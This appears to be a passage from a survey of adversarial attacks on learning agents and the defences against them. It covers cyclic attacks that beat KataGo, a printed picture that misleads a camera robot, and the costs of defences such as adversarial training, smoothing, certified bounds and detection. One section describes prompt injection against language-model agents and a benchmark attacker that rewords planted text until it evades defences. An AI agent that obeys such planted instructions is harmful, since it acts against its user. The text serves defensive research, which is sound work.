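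Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. In each case, Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished program.

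The last column of the table compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence (2022) | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Practice on cyclic positions (to December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on cyclic positions (to May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
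| Practice on cyclic positions (to May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the share for the undefended version at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.

All but one of the attackers in the table used a cyclic attack. The exception, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it. KataGo misjudged the position even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

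Someone who starts from an existing attacker may need less compute than the shares in the table suggest. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used 3,671 GPU-days in total, where one GPU-day is a day's work for a single V100 graphics processor. Of these, 3,378 went into the earlier attacker it was built on. The last stage took only 293, or 0.7% of the victim's 41,511.

The nine rounds brought some benefit. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the program had become weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of games to the version it started from. Finding new attacks was also the slow part, taking 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

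The transformer result is less useful for judging how much compute an attack needs, because the victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days, about a fifth of the attacker's total. But it is good evidence that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer and loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

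Combining convolutional and transformer layers may work better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design lowered the average probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. According to Tseng and colleagues, that test used positions from the existing attack, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. The other defences failed against attackers trained in that way.

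### Go since 2024

*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He had studied the program for months and began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. But he seems to have won by playing Go well. In the second game, he split a large group of KataGo's stones and won the fight that followed, and in the last, he concentrated on territory.

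His match shows how unusual the cyclic attack is. The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to win by ordinary means, and said afterwards that he wasn't confident he could do it again. Using the cyclic attack, the expert on Wang's team won despite a nine-stone disadvantage, though against an older KataGo without the later training. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* gives KataGo's reported speed as 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation is roughly a visit, that is within the range of search where Tseng and colleagues' attacker beat the May 2024 version most of the time.

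KataGo has also released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. It's unclear whether they resist cyclic attacks, and the earlier transformer result gives some reason for doubt.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly against others, without first training an opponent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the idea to a model that generates game moves. The attacker plays only legal moves and picks those most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. The study also includes an attacker that plays the moves to which the model assigns the lowest probability,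 which helps separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of harmful ones.

### A printed picture and a real robot

In the contests above, the attacker's moves took effect exactly as intended, but a physical attacker has to cope with poor lighting, inaccurate colours and a victim that approaches from an unexpected angle. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an attack could survive such variation. Their attacker leaves a printed picture where the victim's camera will see it, rather than competing against the victim.

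The victim was an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. It had learned to drive around a closed playground by going forward or turning left or right, with a reward of 3 for each forward move and −10 for each collision. The attacker wanted the robot to take the action it rated worst.

To make the picture robust, Pan and colleagues optimised it over many simulated conditions at once, placing random parts of it in the camera image, rotating them, and varying the contrast and brightness. They then printed the picture, mounted it in five positions and viewed it from 50 angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across all angles.

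| Position of the picture | Attacker knows the network | Attacker can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The attack therefore still works under real-world variation, but it fails about half the time even with the picture in the best position. Moving the picture to the left reduces the attack's success more than not knowing the network does, so in this case uncertainty about where the victim will be and what it will see matters more than ignorance of its policy.

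A success rate of 50% may be enough for an attacker who needs only one collision, but not for one who needs several wrong moves in a row. The reported rates also lack a comparison with rates for an ordinary picture in the same place, so some of the wrong moves may have happened only because something blocked the robot's view.

Pan and colleagues consider changes to the physical environment, such as the state of a road, to be a more realistic threat than altered observations because they require no access to the agent's software. They tested such changes only in simulation. A learned attack that altered a one-legged robot's masses by at most 10% brought the robot almost exactly to a chosen state. In a driving simulator, where the attacker could change the road's friction and bumps, the learned attack ended only slightly closer to its target than random changes did.

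### Text planted for language-model agents

Agents built on language models read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. An attacker can plant instructions in these to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests defences against this attack. Its attacker rewords the planted text, without changing its meaning, until a version gets past whichever defence is in place. If a developer trains a detector on the successful versions, the attacker can run the same search again. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an agent's actions may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For instance, a stranger's document couldn't supply the address to which the agent sends a file.

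The benchmark reports each result as a single figure without a confidence interval, because each full run is expensive. One success shows that an attacker can get past a defence, but small differences between defences may be due to chance.

As in Go, the attacker takes only actions open to any outsider, can practise against a copy of the victim, and can resume training after each fix. In both cases, a defence's success against known attacks is little evidence that it will stop the next one.

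KataGo loses because it misjudges a kind of position it seldom met in training. A language-model agent's mistake is to obey planted text even though it didn't come from the user, and that text can be an ordinary, familiar instruction. Restricting the agent's sources of information can therefore work as a defence. A Go program can't use this defence, because its opponent places half the stones and it has to take all of them into account.

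## Which defences work, and what does each give up?

Restricting where a language-model agent gets its information protects it from planted text, but the agent loses anything useful in the sources it ignores. Most other defences have a drawback too, usually a lower return when nobody is attacking.

### The price of caution

Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 6, or a fast route worth 10 normally and 0 under attack. If an attack comes with probability $p$, the fast route is worth $10(1-p)$ on average, so the safe route is better when $p$ exceeds 0.4.

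A worst-case planner always takes the safe route, so it gives up 4 whenever no attack comes. If attacks come on 5% of deliveries, the fast route averages 9.5 per delivery, which is 3.5 more than the safe route. The owner may find it hard to estimate the attack probability $p$ from past deliveries, because an attacker has more reason to block a route once robots start using it.

The robot could also take the safe route on a share $q$ of deliveries. Its average return would be $10-4q$ without an attack and $6q$ if the attacker always blocks the fast route. Taking the safe route on half of deliveries, for example, guarantees an average return of 3 but lowers the return without an attack from 10 to 8.

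### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, an attacker interferes while the agent learns, and the agent adjusts to the results. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version for DQN agents. This version periodically adds altered states to the stored experience the agent learns from, choosing alterations that make the agent's value estimates as inconsistent as possible. Zhang and colleagues introduced a later version in 2021, in which the agent trains alongside a learned attacker.

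Adversarial training takes extra computation because the attacker also has to learn and the agent needs additional episodes. Wu and colleagues note that this can rule it out where computing resources are limited.

Regularisation avoids the extra episodes by adding a penalty to the agent's usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare three penalties:

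- SA-Reg, which comes from the state-adversarial model, penalises the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted false observation could cause.
- Radial trains the agent as if the attacker had made better-than-average actions as unlikely as possible and worse-than-average actions as likely as possible.
- WocaR-RL estimates how much each action would earn if the attack continued, and trains the agent to prefer actions that still do well.

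Researchers had repeatedly found that adding SA-Reg made Radial and WocaR-RL more robust. To explain this, Andam and colleagues prove that, for both methods, the loss of return under attack is at most a multiple of the method's own penalty plus a multiple of the SA-Reg penalty. The explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because these limits can be very loose, and lowering a loose limit need not lower the actual loss.

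They also correct the limit on damage that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. The original formula included the immediate loss of reward only once, although an attacker can cause it at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the factor in the limit from 182 to 200.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much normal return the agent gives up. In the two-route example, suppose the objective is the normal return plus $\lambda$ times the worst-case return. The fast route then scores 10 and the safe route $6+6\lambda$, so the agent switches to the safe route when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/3$, which lowers its normal return from 10 to 6. At smaller values of $\lambda$, it takes the fast route and has no protection.

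Developers usually try several values of the weight $\lambda$ and keep the best. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum worst-case return and adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the agent falls short and lowering it otherwise. If the robot had to guarantee a return of 3, this method should lead it towards taking each route half the time. Someone still has to decide which minimum is worth what the agent gives up to meet it.

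Training on one kind of attack may not prepare an agent for another. *TCRL* (2026) points out that many methods protect the reward but neglect the agent's safety constraints, especially when attacks at successive steps are related. A self-driving car could keep most of its return under attack and still break the speed limit more often.

Retraining can also fail completely. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that join the environment as other participants. Victim agents that trained further against three such attackers with fixed policies did not settle on a stable policy and became significantly worse at their normal task.

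### Smoothing and filtering the inputs

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts on it, which makes the attacker's change harder to tell from the noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has size $b$, the attacker can alter the probability of any action at that step by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

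where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, this limit is 10 percentage points for a change of 0.05 and 38 for a change of 0.2. Small changes also add up. If an attacker plans 100 changes of 0.05 in advance, the limit on how much it can alter the probability of any outcome of the episode is 79 points.

The drawback is that the agent's observations are always imprecise. A robot whose position reading is typically off by 20 centimetres can't safely drive through a gap with 10 centimetres to spare.

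Franzmeyer and colleagues tested smoothing and adversarial training. At a small attack budget, they report average improvements of 61% for smoothing and 10% for adversarial training. At a large budget of 0.2, these fell to 15% and 8%. The main text gives the small budget as both 0.02 and 0.05, but the appendix consistently gives 0.05.

The 61% figure is doubtful. The appendix scores each attack by the damage it did, as a percentage, and each of the four reported improvements matches the difference between a single pair of scores, not an average.

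| Attack | Budget | No defence | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 0.05 | 3 | 64 | not given |
| Learned attack | 0.05 | 85 | 50 | 75 |
| Simple attack | 0.2 | 97 | 97 | not given |
| Learned attack | 0.2 | 87 | 72 | 79 |

The only gap of 61 points is in the first row, where the damage was higher with smoothing. Unless the table contains an error, the added noise itself may have made CartPole's pole harder to balance. Against the learned attack, smoothing reduced the damage by 35 points at the small budget and 15 at the large one. The results suggest that smoothing works better against small changes, but they don't support an average improvement of 61%.

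Filters try to remove the attacker's change instead. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, combined three methods to protect a simulated driving agent:

1. The first adds a little random noise.
2. The second is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reconstruct normal observations.
3. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns found in normal observations.

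The agent acts on the average of the three results and needs no retraining. The table gives the average reward, with the collision rate in brackets, on a highway and in a merging task.

| Condition | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.6 (3%) | 11.9 (1%) |
| Attack, no defence | 5.9 (50%) | 2.9 (69%) |
| Attack, random noise only | 6.6 (25%) | 7.9 (39%) |
| Attack, autoencoder only | 6.9 (24%) | 7.8 (39%) |
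| Attack, PCA only | 7.2 (26%) | 8.1 (39%) |
| Attack, all three | 18.4 (9%) | 11.5 (2%) |

The combination recovered about half of the lost reward on the highway and 95% in the merging task. However, Mohan and colleagues tested it only against FGSM, and they computed the attack on the agent without its filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could account for them when computing each change. They also did not run the combined defence without an attack, so its effect on normal driving is unknown.

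Other general methods offer limited protection. Schott and colleagues describe defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first's action probabilities. The second network's choices change more gradually as the input changes, but strong gradient attacks still work against it. Adding noise to actions or rewards during training can prepare an agent for mild variation, but usually not for an attack aimed at it.

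### Certified lower bounds on action values

Instead of making the agent less sensitive to false observations, a defence can work out which action is safest given what might be false. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add such a step to a trained DQN agent. The agent sees $s_{\text{adv}}$ and knows that the true state lies within a distance $\epsilon$. For each action, it wants the lowest Q-value over all the states that are possible,

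$$Q_L(s_{\text{adv}},a) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{B}(s_{\text{adv}},\epsilon)} Q(s,a),$$

and then takes the action with the highest result.

For example, suppose a robot's sensor reports a pedestrian two metres away but could be wrong by a metre. At the reported distance, driving on has a Q-value of 8 and slowing down has 5. Over all possible distances, driving on could be worth as little as −5, while slowing down is worth at least 4. The robot therefore slows down, and gives up 3 points of Q-value if the sensor was right.

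Computing $Q_L$ exactly is too slow for many robots, so Everett and colleagues compute a value guaranteed to be no higher. They pass the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. The method can lose precision at units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, because it encloses each unit's response between two straight lines. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the output can't be below 0, but the lower line reaches −0.75. Such errors accumulate through the network, which can make the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

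The method made agents more robust to noise and attacks in pedestrian avoidance, CartPole and the Atari game Pong. It can also use a different error limit for each sensor, which matters when one input is a position and another an angle.

The certificate depends on the network's own Q-values. If the network wrongly gives a dangerous action a high Q-value, a guaranteed lower bound on that value doesn't make the action safe. A DQN agent trained without an attacker also estimates future rewards as if nobody will interfere later. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than $\epsilon$.

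### Detection followed by a fallback

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend adding a detector and switching to a safer mode of operation when it raises the alarm. Suppose the robot normally takes the fast route but switches to the safe one after an alarm. The detector gives a false alarm on 3% of normal deliveries, as theirs did, and catches a share $h$ of attacks before the robot sets off. The average return is

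$$(1-p)(10 - 4 \times 0.03) + 6hp.$$

False alarms reduce the average return by 0.12 per normal delivery. If the detector catches every attack, it raises the average return when more than about 2% of deliveries are attacked, and the robot also does better than one that always takes the safe route. But a perfect illusory attack triggers the alarm no more often than normal operation does, so $h$ is also 3%. The detector then raises the average return only if $p$ exceeds 0.4, when the robot should take the safe route anyway.

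This defence needs a fallback that is available in time, and Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. A safety shield, which blocks a dangerous action and substitutes a safe one, can serve as a fallback. But Schott and colleagues point out that to build a shield, designers must know the dangers in advance and write rules for them.

An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose by showing the robot one impossible reading. The robot would then be forced onto the safe route, and its owner would lose 4. Existing detectors may also miss attackers who act only as participants, because every observation is then genuine. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that both detectors and noise-based defences work only against attackers who manipulate the environment.

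### Planning for an attacker who knows the defence

McMahan and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't prepare for one particular attack, because the attacker may change its method or lie about it. In their model, the agent commits to a policy $\pi$ first, and the attacker then picks its best response. The agent looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is an attack policy, $BR(\pi)$ contains the attacks that serve the attacker best against $\pi$, and $V_1$ is the agent's expected return. If several attacks serve the attacker equally well, the agent assumes the one that is worst for itself. This is called a Stackelberg game.

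Observation attacks make this problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues show this with an attacker who must always replace each state with a fixed observation. The agent then faces an ordinary partially observable MDP, where finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. Policies with memory may do better, but there are far more of them to search.

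The problem becomes tractable if the agent sees the full state and the attacker can't falsify it. For action attacks in a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards from the last step:

1. For each state and each action it might choose, it works out which replacement the attacker would prefer.
2. It picks the action that leaves it best off after the replacement.
3. It records the resulting value and moves back one step.

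In symbols, for step $h$,

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \min_{a^\dagger \in BR_h(s,a)} \Big[ r_h(s,a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\,V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

A similar calculation covers attacks on the state and on rewards with finitely many possible values. It finds the best memoryless defence in polynomial time, even if the attacker isn't simply trying to lower the agent's return. If the attacker is only trying to lower the return, the agent can also compute or learn its best defence efficiently for tasks without a fixed end.

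McMahan and colleagues tried this on the lava grid described earlier, where replacing the agent's actions had reduced its value from 3 to −160. The agent had information about which two regions were open to attack, and its new policy passed between them, keeping the full value of 3 even under the strongest attack. The defence gave up no value here because an equally good path avoided both regions, which won't be true in every environment.

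They claim that the defence achieves at least the game's value whatever the attack. This is true if the attacker wants to minimise the agent's return, because no other permitted attack can do more harm. It may not be true if the attacker has another aim. Suppose an attacker would lose more than it gained by blocking the robot's fast route. Its best response is to leave the route alone, so the planned defence is to take that route, with an expected return of 10. A different attacker who blocks the route anyway reduces the return to 0.

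The guarantee also covers only manipulations included in the model. McMahan and colleagues say that even an optimal defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker, and suggest improving detection so that an attacker can do less without being caught.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies the hard case, in which the attacker falsifies observations and both sides can remember the past. Memory can help an agent work out its true state despite a false observation. Suppose the attacker can't disguise one state, and that state always leads to the same next one. An agent that remembers seeing the first state then knows it is in the second, whatever the attacker shows it.

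They prove that there may be no policy, even one with memory, that is the best defence from every starting state, so they compute a defence for a given probability distribution over starting states. They split each step in two, so that the attacker first picks an observation and the agent then acts, and adapt an existing algorithm for games in which only one player sees the true state. This gives an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy.

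The algorithm's drawback is the computation it needs. Kaplowitz and colleagues ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, where it looked 12 steps ahead. That is useful progress, but many real tasks last much longer than that.

### Did the attackers know about the defence?

An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most studies of defences for AI agents don't include adaptive attacks in their tests. In machine learning more generally, many defences that seemed effective at first have failed soon after release for this reason.

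By this standard, the 2025 driving defence has passed only an easy test. Andam and colleagues (2026) used a harder one, testing their agents on several continuous control tasks against a large and varied group of adaptive attackers. Kaplowitz and colleagues include adaptation in the calculation itself, since the attacker's strategy is close to the best response to the agent's.

*Trident* (2026) shows that testing defences against a fixed attacker can be misleading. It uses language models to write programs that attack reinforcement learning agents defending simulated computer networks. In the CAGE 4 simulation, these attacks worsened the performance of four leading defenders by an average of 628% (the drop can exceed 100% because scores can be negative). In another simulation, CyberWheel, they reduced the reward by 99%. Attackers that followed conventional fixed rules had missed these weaknesses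 entirely.

### What uncertainty means for design

Predictable dynamics make attacks easier to detect. Suppose an attacker raises the slip rate on the parcel robot's tiles from 5% to 20%. If rubber mats lowered the normal rate to 1%, the same 15-percentage-point increase would provide about twice as much evidence per move, so detection would take about half as long. But the mats cost money, and they help an attacker who needs a long sequence of moves to go as planned.

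Designers should also be careful about what they treat as harmless noise, because some apparent randomness comes from missing information that an extra measurement could supply. Suppose the tiles are wet a quarter of the time, and the robot's slip rate is 17% when they are wet and 1% when they are dry, for an average of 5%. If an attacker raises the rate on dry tiles to 5%, a detector that uses only the average will find nothing unusual on dry days. A detector that also measures the water will eventually detect that the robot is slipping five times as often as it should.

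An agent that uses smoothing can run its detector on the original observations and add noise only afterwards, before choosing an action, so the added noise need not make an attack harder to detect.

A randomised policy can prevent the attacker from planning around the agent's action, but only if the attacker must act before seeing that action. McMahan and colleagues show that randomising does not help the agent in the cases they can solve, where the attacker sees the chosen action first.

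Suppose the robot has a second fast route, worth 8, and the attacker can block only one of the two and must choose before the robot leaves. A robot that always takes the same fast route gets 0 when the attacker blocks it. If the robot takes the first with probability 4/9 and the second with probability 5/9, it averages 4.4 whichever one the attacker blocks. Without an attack, it averages 8.9 instead of the 10 it would get by always taking the first. The safe route, worth 6, is the better defence here, but randomising would beat a safe route worth less than 4.4.

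After a perfect illusory attack or training in a false environment, only trusted sensors or clean data can give the agent the information it lacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore call for better protection of the channels that carry observations to the agent.

The two-route example shows how much a trusted sensor could be worth. If the sensor always revealed whether the fast route was under attack, the robot would average $10(1-p)+6p$. At $p = 0.4$, this is 8.4, compared with 6 without the sensor, so the sensor is worth 2.4 per delivery. At $p = 0.01$, it is worth only 0.06. The sensor must also be out of the attacker's reach, so a second camera on the same compromised connection would be worth nothing.
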